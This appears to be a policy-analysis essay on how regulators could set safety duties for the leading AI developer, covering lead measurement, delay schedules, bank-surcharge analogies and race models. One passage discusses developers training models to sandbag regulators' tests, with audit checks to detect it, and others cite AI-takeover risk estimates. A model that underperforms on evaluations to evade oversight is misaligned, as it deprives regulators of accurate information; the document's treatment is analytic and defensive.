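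Top Runner applies to the average of what each manufacturer sells, so a company can sell an inefficient refrigerator if its others are efficient enough. Averaging is sensible for electricity use, where only the total matters. It would be a serious mistake for AI models that could help someone make biological weapons, because attackers would choose the developer's worst-protected model. An AI version would have to apply the target to every model with that ability.

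The time limits would have to be different too. Refrigerator makers could wait several years because an inefficient refrigerator does little harm in the meantime. If A proves that a new safeguard works, B should have to adopt it before B's own system becomes dangerous, which in the example happens six months after A's does. A regulator could allow more time for safeguards against dangers that no follower's system is close to posing.

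### Will the leader hide its best safeguards?

If every safeguard that a developer demonstrates becomes compulsory, the developer may prefer not to demonstrate any. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman analysed it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), using the example of a factory that earns a bonus for beating its target. If the factory does well this year, the planners raise next year's target, so its manager has a reason to hold back.

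In Weitzman's model, the planners add a share, λ, of this year's extra output to next year's target, which reduces the factory's bonuses in later years. If the manager discounts future income at a rate r per year, one more unit of output is worth only r/(r + λ) of its normal bonus. With a discount rate of 10%, that unit is worth 0.1/0.6, or about 17%, of its normal bonus if the planners add half of the extra output to the target, and 50% if they add a tenth.

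Frequent reviews make the problem worse. If the planners changed the target every two years instead of every year, the discount rate between reviews would be 21%, and the manager would keep about 30% of the normal bonus instead of 17%. An AI regulator has to accept some of this problem, because a floor that rises slowly would fall behind the systems it covers.

But the factory's higher target applied only to the factory, while a higher floor would also apply to A's competitors. A might therefore want to reveal a safeguard to raise their costs. Suppose a new monitoring system costs A $10 million a year and would cost B $30 million. If the regulator makes it compulsory, B has to charge more or spend less on research, and A gains some of the business B loses. A is better off overall if it gains more than $10 million a year, a third of what B has to spend. If A intends to use the system anyway,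 the rule costs it nothing extra, so any gain leaves it better off.

Companies have supported rules in similar circumstances. In 1986, the chemical company DuPont backed international limits on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, while it was working on substitutes. Historians disagree about how much the prospect of selling those substitutes influenced its decision.

A is likely to hide a safeguard, or not develop it at all, when the safeguard is expensive to run or makes the product worse, when rivals could copy it cheaply, and when outsiders can't see whether A has it. The temptation is greatest if only the leader has to meet the new standard, because A alone then bears the cost. A is likely to reveal a safeguard that it already uses, that customers value, or that rivals would struggle to match. Raising the floor thus encourages more openness than raising the leader standard, as long as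 the rule soon applies to rivals.

Some of the safeguards that A reveals may do more to hurt rivals than to protect people. For example, a developer can continuously monitor users only if it controls access to the model. Requiring such monitoring of every developer would effectively ban downloadable models, which would benefit companies that sell access to closed ones. Such a ban could still be right for a model that helps people make biological weapons. The regulator should test how much monitoring reduces the danger before deciding, and should not extend the rule to harmless models just because the leader recommends it.

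Inspections would make it harder for A to hide safeguards. ARI wants government examiners to look at every covered developer's safety practices, including those for systems used only inside the company. An examiner could then find a safeguard that A uses but hasn't made public. But inspections can't uncover a safeguard that A chose not to develop, so the government also has to fund safety research outside the leading companies. If independent researchers are likely to discover the same safeguard within a year, the floor will rise whatever A does, and A gains little by holding back.

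## Can anyone measure how far ahead the leader is?

The examples so far have assumed that A leads B by six months. A regulator applying a position trigger would have to estimate the lead from test scores, release dates and whatever the companies disclose. Researchers already publish such estimates for real models, but estimates for the same model can range from two to eight months behind the frontier, depending on the method.

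### Four ways to measure a lead

The simplest measure is the time between the leader's score on a test and the follower's matching score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this measure to downloadable models. For each one, Raschka counted the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or better score and the publication of the downloadable model's weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December no better downloadable model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

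A lag like this measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current ability. A regulator would often prefer to know how long the follower will take to match what the leader can do today, and the two numbers are equal only if both developers keep improving at the same rate. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index that Raschka used, and Kimi scored 337. Nobody can say how many months that 31-point gap represents until a downloadable model reaches 368. Anthropic's promise to delay when no competitor will soon have a comparable model depends on a forecast of how long competitors will take to catch up.

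A combined index immediately shows how many points ahead the leader is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges the results of many tests into one score. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests. GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Points are hard to convert into months, though. Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models had trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January 2026. It compared those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Such mismatches arise partly because progress comes in jumps. The first closed model to pass a follower's old score may beat it by several points on the same day, which widens the gap in points but not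 in months. The number of months a point represents also changes. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, so a follower now gains the same number of points in less time.

Another measure is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Testers time people on tasks of many lengths, then find the length at which the model succeeds about half the time. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research did this with 291 hacking tasks and found that the length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, if A's system could handle eight-hour tasks and B's four-hour tasks, A would be 5.7 months ahead.

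A model's measured ability depends heavily on how many tokens testers let it use. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of the tasks it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If task length doubles every 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress. A regulator that tested one model with the small budget and another with the large one could easily rank them in the wrong order.

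A fourth measure converts the ratio between the leader's and the follower's largest training runs into time, using the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Kumar and Manning cite. Epoch's rough estimates are 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which came out a month later. By this measure, xAI was 15 to 18 months ahead of OpenAI. But OpenAI was slightly ahead on Epoch's index, where GPT-5 scored 150 and Grok 4 scored 147.

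### How large are the leads now?

The leading company is barely ahead of the runner-up. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's best model 50. On Epoch's index in June, Claude Fable 5 had 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 160, according to ProPakistani. A one-point difference means little, because Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro ran from 156 to 167.

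Leads this small don't last long. Between February 2024 and mid-2026, first place on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. GPT-4 held first place the longest, for a year, followed by OpenAI's o1 at a little over three months.

Closed models have a longer lead over downloadable ones. The best downloadable models are mostly Chinese, so researchers often use them to estimate America's lead over China. In April the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at about four to eight months. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, wrote in May that American systems were "at least several months ahead" and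 that such estimates were uncertain. It added that Chinese labs seem to be keeping their best models closed, so comparisons based on downloadable models may overstate America's lead.

| Lead | Measure | Estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company over runner-up | Artificial Analysis's main index | 1 point | October 2026 |
| Closed over downloadable models | Raschka's comparison | 93 days | December 2026 |
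| Closed over downloadable models | Epoch AI's general index | 4 months | January to May 2026 |
| Closed over downloadable models | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| United States over China | CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | April 2026 |
| United States over China | AI Futures Project's judgement | 4 to 8 months | 2026 |

Researchers disagree on whether followers are catching up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general lead of closed models had widened slightly since October 2025, when it was about three months. AISI found that their lead in hacking had narrowed to between four and seven months, after being between six and ten months through most of 2025.

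### One model, four different leads

The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart of downloadable models, shows DeepSeek's V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index. AISI put it five months behind on separate hacking tasks and more than seven months behind on a long simulated attack, and CAISI put it eight months behind. A rule for any leader more than three months ahead would exempt the leader under the first result but not under the other three.

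Some of the difference comes from whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that downloadable models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. A developer can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its models' scores more than their general ability. A regulator should therefore trust private tests more, and replace their questions before they leak.

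New tests can suddenly change the measured lead, however. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, it moved 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. The leader's margin over the best open model grew from 3 points to 12, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open even though Moonshot didn't publish the model's weights until about a week later. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind. A company could become subject to the leader standard because a testing firm changed its tests.

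The regulator also has to decide which models count. In June, Claude Fable 5 led the same index with 60 points, but nobody could use it. The best available model, Claude Opus 4.8, had 56 and GPT-5.5 had 55, Artificial Analysis reported. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was therefore five points if Fable 5 counted and one point if only available models did.

### Fixed and moving compute thresholds

A law based on training compute avoids most of these problems, which explains why legislators like it. But as training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more developers, including many that are nowhere near the lead, and as methods improve, increasingly capable models fall below it. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴. Kimi used little more than a quarter of the compute and scored 22 points higher, yet only GPT-4 is above the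 EU's threshold.

Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, which count publicly released models, show the first kind of drift:

| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP grows more than elevenfold in three years, while the moving threshold covers about the same number of new models every year. A regulator can also narrow the moving threshold to models trained with at least about a third of the compute used in the largest run, which would cover six to eight new models a year.

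The forecast's median for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 24 Epoch had found. By mid-April 2025 there were about 30, including two above 10²⁶, and at that pace the year would have ended with about 45. Outsiders can't easily check the later years because Epoch has no compute estimate for most leading closed models released in 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Kumar and Manning's ranges for the end of 2026 are wide, at 51 to 119 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 12 to 38 above 10²⁶. Only the companies and the regulators they report to could say whether the true numbers fall within those ranges.

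Their forecast probably understates how many capable models there are. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so neither total would include them. Yet all three scored about as well as leading closed models from mid-2025.

A moving threshold has its own faults. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, a developer that repeats today's largest run in 19 months will be just outside the factor-of-ten rule. Better methods will make its model more capable than today's, but the developer will face weaker standards. A single huge run can also exempt other developers. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just low enough to cover GPT-5. If another company then used 10²⁷ FLOP to train a disappointing model, the threshold would double, and a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-5 would fall below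 it.

A moving threshold helps a regulator with limited staff decide which developers to examine first. But it is a bad way to decide who may skip safeguards, because other developers' training runs don't make a model any safer.

### What public scores miss

Developers finish models before they release them, and some hold them back longer than others. Suppose A keeps its best model private for three months and B for one. If public scores show A six months ahead, A's real lead is eight months (six plus three minus one). If A never releases the model, B may appear to be in front. Raschka cautions that, for the figures above, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The problem gets worse when a careful leader delays a release, as Anthropic did in November, because the delay makes its lead look smaller.

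An average can also hide a lead in one field. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on a version of its index that covers only hacking. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's overall index but had the best score of any model on one of the index's nine tests, which measures work in a computer's command line. Claude Opus 5.5 led the overall index but only three of the nine tests. If the government is worried about biological weapons, it needs to know which company leads in biology, and that may not be the one with the best average.

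Distillation and other copying also complicate measurement, because part of a follower's progress may depend on the leader. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind American companies but would take about a year to catch up if those companies stopped, because it would have less to copy.

This affects how much of its lead A loses during a delay. The earlier examples assumed that B keeps its pace while A waits, so A loses two months of its six-month lead in a two-month delay. But if B would need a year to close that lead while A stood still, B moves at half its usual speed during the delay, and A loses only one month. Nobody has measured this effect directly, and it would be smaller between two American companies that do most of their own research. But a regulator that ignores it will overestimate how much of its lead a company loses by pausing.

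### How could a developer understate its lead?

A developer that wants to avoid the leader standard can report scores from a low-effort setting without falsifying anything. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's index at its highest level of effort and 35 at its lowest, one point below Anthropic's much smaller Haiku 5.5. The developer can also describe a finished model as an early version still in training, or test it without the software tools that its own researchers use.

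It could go further and train the model to do badly on the regulator's tests, a practice called sandbagging. The AI Futures Project expects companies to be tempted by this if better scores bring tighter limits, but it thinks auditors could probably catch them. An evaluator with the same access as an employee could do several things that an outsider can't:

1. List every model that the company is training or using internally, and check the list against records of how it uses its chips.
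2. Run the tests itself, with the highest effort setting and a large budget.
3. Train a copy of the model briefly on similar tasks. If a little training produces a sudden jump in the score, the ability was probably there already.
4. Search the company's research records, with the help of AI auditors, for training that would teach a model to fail.

Only the second of these is possible with a public model. A company that only answers an auditor's questions could leave a secret model off the list. The third check isn't conclusive, because some training teaches a model new skills. The evaluator would have to compare the improvement with what the same training does to models that have no reason to hide skills.

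An evaluator with full access to A still can't measure its lead without knowing what B has built. B, too, may want to hide its best model, because doing so makes A look further ahead. American law could give evaluators access to both companies but not to labs in China, so any estimate of the American lead will depend on public models and intelligence reports. A capability trigger is much easier to apply, because the evaluator needs to test only the model in question.

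### Naming the wrong leader, or none

A regulator using these measures would sometimes impose the leader standard on a company that isn't ahead and sometimes fail to impose it on one that is.

Suppose the regulator's estimates of a company's lead have a standard error of two months, which is optimistic given the results for DeepSeek, and the leader standard applies when the estimate is above three months. A company whose true lead is one month would have a 16% chance of facing the leader standard by mistake, and a company whose true lead is six months would have a 7% chance of escaping it. Raising the threshold to five months would cut the first company's chance of being wrongly included to 2% but raise the second's chance of escaping to 31%. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, but better tests can reduce both.

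Which error is worse depends on what the standard requires of the leader. If it requires letting in an extra auditor, a company wrongly named as leader loses some money and staff time. If it requires a two-month delay, that company could lose its position to a rival that was ahead all along and had no extra duties. A regulator can therefore ask for access on weak evidence, but it needs much stronger evidence to order a delay. Anthropic and OpenAI are one point apart, so it would be sensible to inspect both companies and not to delay either because of its rank.

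The size of the lead matters, as well as who holds it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator that limits both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the total delay. In the main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows 12 more because it believes a rival would need that long to catch up. The necessary safety research would take at least 17.2 months at the expected productivity, so it can fit into the 30 months only if it is at least 57% as productive as expected. If the rival needed only six months to catch up, the developer would have 24 months in total, and the research would have to be at least 72% as productive as expected. A regulator that overestimated the lead would therefore have promised more safety than it could deliver in the time available.

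Missing a leader is also less random than the 7% suggests. The public tests are most likely to miss a company that keeps a very capable model to itself, which is where the case for outside oversight of a leader is strongest. Repeating the tests wouldn't help, because they would miss the same model each time. Inspectors need access to internal models at every company that could plausibly be ahead, before anyone knows which one is.

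## How should the gap grow with the lead?

A developer two years ahead can take precautions that would make a developer two weeks ahead lose its lead. A regulator therefore needs a schedule that sets a developer's duties according to the length of its lead. The schedule's shape affects how tempting it is to cheat, and its slope determines how much of the lead goes into safety.

### Steps, bands and curves

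Suppose the leader's only extra duty is to wait, while developer B keeps working. These three schedules agree when developer A is exactly six months ahead:

- With a single step, A waits two months if its lead is at least six months, and otherwise doesn't wait.
- With bands, A waits one month for every full three months of lead.
- With a smooth curve, A waits for a third of its lead.

| A's lead | Single step | Bands | Smooth curve |
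|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | No wait | No wait | 5 days |
| 5.9 months | No wait | 1 month | Almost 2 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 1 year | 2 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 years | 2 months | 8 months | 8 months |

The single step gives A a strong reason to keep its lead just under six months. At 5.9 months A keeps its whole lead, but at six months it has to wait and ends up only four months ahead. It would need a lead of more than 7.9 months to end up more than 5.9 months ahead. The bands have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a lead of 6 to 6.9 months leaves A no better off than a lead of 5.9. Under the smooth curve, every extra month of lead leaves A about 20 days further ahead after the wait.

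If A really slows its research to stay below six months, the rule has achieved part of its purpose. But A could also hide a model or put off a test, which would be a much smaller sacrifice. A smooth curve removes only the large reward for hiding the last few days of lead. A would still be tempted to hide more, since each month of lead it hides saves it ten days of waiting.

A smooth curve also reduces the effect of small measurement errors. If the regulator overestimates the lead by a month, A waits ten days too long under the curve, but could wait two months too long under the single step. Large errors are a problem for any schedule. Published estimates put DeepSeek's V4 Pro between 2.2 and eight months behind, so the curve would require a wait of between about three weeks and almost three months, depending on the estimate used.

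Some duties, such as having an outside inspector, can't increase gradually with a company's lead because a company either meets them or doesn't. The regulator should start these duties at a small lead and keep compliance costs low, so that A gains little by staying below the threshold.

### How banks respond to bands

Bank regulators have used a banded schedule for more than a decade to set how much capital a bank needs, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Banks need top-quality capital worth at least 4.5% of their risk-adjusted assets, plus a 2.5% buffer, according to AcadiFi's *How is the G-SIB score calculated*. The banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world's financial system must add a surcharge.

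The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* sets out the international version. The committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, scores each bank in five equally weighted categories: size, links with other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border business. For each measure, it divides the bank's amount by the total for a large sample of banks and multiplies by 10,000. The sample's total exposures were about €112 trillion at the end of 2024, so a bank with exposures of €3 trillion would score 267 for size. If it also scored 267 in the other categories, it would fall in the second band.

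| Score | Surcharge | Total with the common 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 130 | None | 7% |
| 130–229 | 1% | 8% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 8.5% |
| 330–429 | 2% | 9% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 10.5% |

The 7% corresponds to the floor in AI safety standards, and the surcharge corresponds to the gap. A bank that moves down a band has a smaller surcharge, but it must still hold the 7% required of every bank.

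The score is relative, so if every bank in the sample doubled in size, no bank's score would change. The system could become more dangerous without any bank having to hold a larger share of capital. The United States therefore calculates a second score with fixed multipliers, based mostly on global totals from 2012 and 2013, and gives each bank the higher of the two surcharges. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) explains that fixed multipliers also make planning easier, because a bank's score then depends only on its own business.

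The fixed score has the opposite fault, since it rises as the economy grows. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined scores of the eight American banks in the scheme rose by 18% under the fixed method and fell by 3% under the relative one. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed dividing most of the fixed multipliers by 1.2 and then adjusting them each year for economic growth. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reported in December that six American banks faced higher surcharges under American rules than under international ones. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve was then preparing to finalise its changes.

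The Federal Reserve calls systemic risk "inherently a relative concept", because a bank's failure does less damage in a larger economy. A leading AI company's power over others is also relative, but the danger of its system helping someone make a biological weapon doesn't depend on the company's lead. An AI regulator could copy the American arrangement for banks by setting one group of duties based on what a company's system can do and another based on the company's lead, then applying whichever is stricter.

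Banks near the edge of a band may also shrink temporarily to avoid a higher surcharge. Most of the measures use figures from 31 December, so a bank can reduce its business at the end of the year and expand again in January, a practice called window dressing. The economics blog himaginary (2025), in *G-SIBsはウィンドウ・ドレッシング行動を取っているか?*, reproduces the abstract of a study by Kamil Pliszka and Carina Schlam of Germany's central bank. They found that banks subject to the surcharge cut the relevant exposures at year-end by about twice as much as other banks. The pattern was strongest among banks near a threshold or with high surcharges.

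Banks might shrink at year-end for other reasons, such as tax or accounting. To isolate the surcharge's effect, *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in behaviour between banks that a rule affects more and those it affects less. In a summary of that work, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) attributed about half of the year-end fall in derivatives that banks trade directly with each other to the surcharge. That half amounts to 3–5% of global activity each year.

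Some of these banks lowered their requirements. Investment Executive reported on a study in which a few EU banks appeared to have escaped the surcharge altogether in some years. The European Central Bank pointed out that a relative score creates winners and losers when the measurements are wrong, because one bank's smaller share makes the others' shares larger. In AI, if A hides its best model, the regulator may decide that B is the leader and make B wait.

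The Basel Committee called window dressing "unacceptable" and proposed using annual averages instead of year-end figures, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”*. The Federal Reserve's proposal also uses averages, and it narrows the bands so that the surcharge would rise almost smoothly. Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* reports steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. The reform would make the rule harder to game but also less strict, since the average surcharge would fall from 2.7% to 2.3%.

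Averaging would help less with AI. A bank has to keep shrinking its business to keep its average down, which costs it money all year, while A can keep a finished model secret for months at little cost.

### How much of its lead should A spend?

A toy calculation, invented for illustration, shows how the best delay depends on the lead. Developer A has a lead of L months and delays for d of them. Without a delay, its system would have a 20% chance (r0) of causing a catastrophe. Safety work during the delay reduces that chance at a rate σ of 0.1 a month, which removes about 9.5% of the remaining risk each month.

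The longer A waits, the more likely B is to overtake it. The calculation sets the probability p at (d/L)², so A has a 25% chance of losing its place if it uses half its lead and is certain to lose it if it uses all of it. If B overtakes, B's system brings a risk r1, which is 30% if B is careless and 20% if B is as safe as A was before the delay. The total risk is then:

(1 − p) × r0 × e^(−σd) + p × r1

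Without a delay, the total risk is 20%. The delays that make it as small as possible are:

| A's lead | Best delay if B's risk is 30% | Total risk | Best delay if B's risk is 20% | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1 months | 18.8% | 2.2 months | 17.2% |
| 6 months | 2.0 months | 17.9% | 3.3 months | 16.1% |
| 12 months | 4.5 months | 15.2% | 6.2 months | 13.2% |
| 24 months | 9.1 months | 11.2% | 11.1 months | 9.5% |

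A longer lead justifies a longer delay because each month of waiting is less likely to let B overtake A. Waiting two months gives B a 25% chance of overtaking if the lead is four months, but less than a 3% chance if it is twelve. If B is careless and the lead is two weeks, the best delay is less than a day.

A safer follower also justifies a longer delay. When A is four months ahead, cutting B's risk from 30% to 20% doubles the best delay, because losing the race matters less. Raising the floor is one way to make B safer, so a government can more easily justify a strict standard for A once it has set decent standards for B.

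The results depend heavily on how the chance of being overtaken grows with delay. Squaring d/L means that the first few weeks of delay add almost no risk. If the probability were simply d/L, a developer four months ahead of a careless rival shouldn't wait at all, and one twelve months ahead should wait only 2.6 months. The squared version is reasonable if A has a good estimate of its lead. If B might be much closer than it looks, the early weeks are more dangerous and A should wait less.

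The best delay also depends on the productivity of safety research, σ, but higher productivity doesn't always lengthen it. With a twelve-month lead and a careless B, cutting σ to 0.02 reduces the best delay from 4.5 months to 2.4, because waiting achieves little. Doubling σ to 0.2 leaves it at about 4.5 months, because A gets most of the benefit sooner. The calculation also assumes that only the system that gets there first can cause a catastrophe, and that B neither speeds up nor becomes more careful while A waits.

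### Slowing a whole country down

OpenAI and Anthropic are almost level, so a schedule based on the lead between them would currently require very little delay. America's lead over China is longer, and American companies can use it to slow down together. If they all slow down by the same amount, a company that is behind can't use the leader's delay to overtake it.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed four ways to do this in August 2026:

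1. In a temporary pause, companies would use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training better models. The government could start almost immediately, but companies might stockpile training data for later, and their staff would still find ways to run models more cheaply.
2. Under compute minimums, each company would use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research. That leaves 5% for making models more capable.
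3. Under a rule about older models, companies could use AI to help with AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. They would probably release models to the public before using them to speed up their own research, so the public would no longer be far behind.
4. Under a risk cap, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The government would then set a limit, such as 1% a month for each company.

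The project suggests starting with the simplest option and moving through either the second or the third towards the risk cap as assessors gain experience. Because safety research is hard to tell from capability research, the project would make companies publish whatever they do with the 25%. A company that secretly used it to improve its models would then pay the full cost and share the results with every competitor. However, a company that has to publish the details may keep its best models and methods out of safety research, so the project would start at around 5% and let companies keep some secrets.

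The project considers a well-run risk cap the best of the four. It would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, while a compute limit only makes the company slower. But a risk cap relies on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them to find that everything was safe, and a hostile government could use the risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit applies the same percentages to everyone, which makes favouritism easier to spot.

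A monthly cap also allows more total risk when development takes longer. The project's example assumes three companies and a critical period of 18 months, which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats top experts at almost everything. It puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75% without a cap and about 40% with one. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined risk of about 42% after 18 months. If the rules stretched the period to 30 months, the same cap would allow 60%. The government would have to lower the cap as it lengthened the delay, or limit the total risk instead.

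### Which rule makes the best use of a year?

The project thinks China would need a year to catch up, so Gan gives the leading developer a budget of 12 months' delay. The developer must stay within this budget at every level of capability, since a rival could overtake it in the middle of the period as well as at the end.

Gan then compares rules for spending the budget. Every rule starts from the project's 75% chance of catastrophe and uses exactly a year of lead. The last two columns assume first that safety research is a quarter as productive, and then that it benefits from the growth in computing power.

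| Rule | Main scenario | Research a quarter as productive | Research grows with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute minimums | −59 points | −15 points | −71 points |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | −55 | −21 | −68 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | −12 | −6 | −17 |
| Risk cap | −11 | +25 | −74 |
| Older models for AI research | −7 | +12 | −36 |

The two rules that move a lot of computing power into safety research early do well in all three columns, while the risk cap ranges from best to worst. The cap has no effect until the danger reaches the limit, which in the main scenario happens after 13 of the 18 months. The developer then slows down when it already has a dangerous system, and a small monthly risk adds up over a long delay. If safety research were only half as productive as expected, staying under the cap would take 25 months of lead, more than twice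 the budget.

These figures describe one particular way of obeying a cap, in which the developer slows down only when it has to. Gan finds a better way, called learn-then-replay:

1. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't make its models more capable.
2. It then follows its original development plan a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so work that would have taken half of it now takes an eighth.
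3. It spends the other seven-eighths on safety research until the end of the period.

This keeps the risk under the monthly cap even if safety research is 31% less productive than expected. The total chance of catastrophe is 8% in that case and 2% if the research goes as expected. But customers get nothing for 30 months, and no company could survive that without outside money. Over five years the loss is only 13% of the value of the developer's services, because the services would be worth far more in the later years.

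A regulator confident that safety research works well could choose a cheaper version, in which the developer would spend seven and a half months on safety alone, then divide its computing power between capability research (21%), safety (40%) and customers (39%). That would give up about 4% of the five-year value and leave an 8% risk. Better evidence about how well safety research works would therefore save customers a lot of money.

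Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about when to slow down. The project argues that extra time is most valuable late, because the danger is greatest then and more capable AI can help with safety work. It criticises fixed compute limits because they gain most of their time too early. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year pause for safety research works best at the very beginning, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, because whatever researchers learn then protects every later system.

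The disagreement is partly about whether early safety research still works on later, more capable models. Gan tested a case in which half of the early knowledge becomes useless by the end and better models make safety research three times as productive. In that case, the best time to pause was just after the ninth month, but waiting until then reduced the final risk only from 30% to 27%. Pausing at the start is therefore a reasonable choice even under assumptions that favour waiting, at least if the government can manage only one long pause.

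All of these percentages start from the AI Futures Project's guesses, and other forecasters put the danger much lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%. The ranking of the rules is more useful than the sizes of the reductions, though the ranking also depends on how safety research works. Gan also assumes that developers obey the rules and that regulators can measure the risk.

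The time available for delay is less certain than Gan's model assumes. The model treats the rival as a fixed deadline, so the developer can use all 12 months of its lead without any chance of being overtaken. In the toy calculation, that chance grows with each month of delay, and a developer with a 12-month lead and a careless rival should use only 4.5 months. The AI Futures Project would let the government relax the risk limit if China sped up, but a government that had already used the whole year would have no time left to respond. It would be safer to commit to four or five months at first and extend the delay only if new evidence showed that the rival was still far behind.

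## What do one-shot race models say about two standards?

In the toy calculation above, developer B's system carried the same risk however long A waited. But B also has to decide how careful to be, and it may decide differently if A slows down. Race models let every developer choose. The simplest are one-shot models, in which each developer sets its level of safety once and can't react to what the others do. (Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study firms that keep adjusting their speed.)

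### How the race works

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early one-shot model that later researchers have often extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
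- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's win.

If enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. If it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

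Capability and safety have the same units, so one unit of capability is the advantage a team gives up by going from no precautions to full ones. Suppose full precautions would take 30 months and enmity is 0.8. Developer A's six-month lead over B is then worth 0.2 units.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the result takes only a few lines to derive. Call A's lead Δ. If A chooses safety s, B can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most about s − Δ to B. If B lets A win, B gets (1 − e)s. Undercutting A therefore pays only if

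s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e

A wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, A chooses 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. B chooses 0.05. If B's capability is 1 and A's is 1.2, both score 0.95. A is assumed to win ties, though it could also break the tie by taking very slightly less care.

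*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same formula for the leader as a special case of a broader model. It also finds that the follower's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, which gives the same 0.05.

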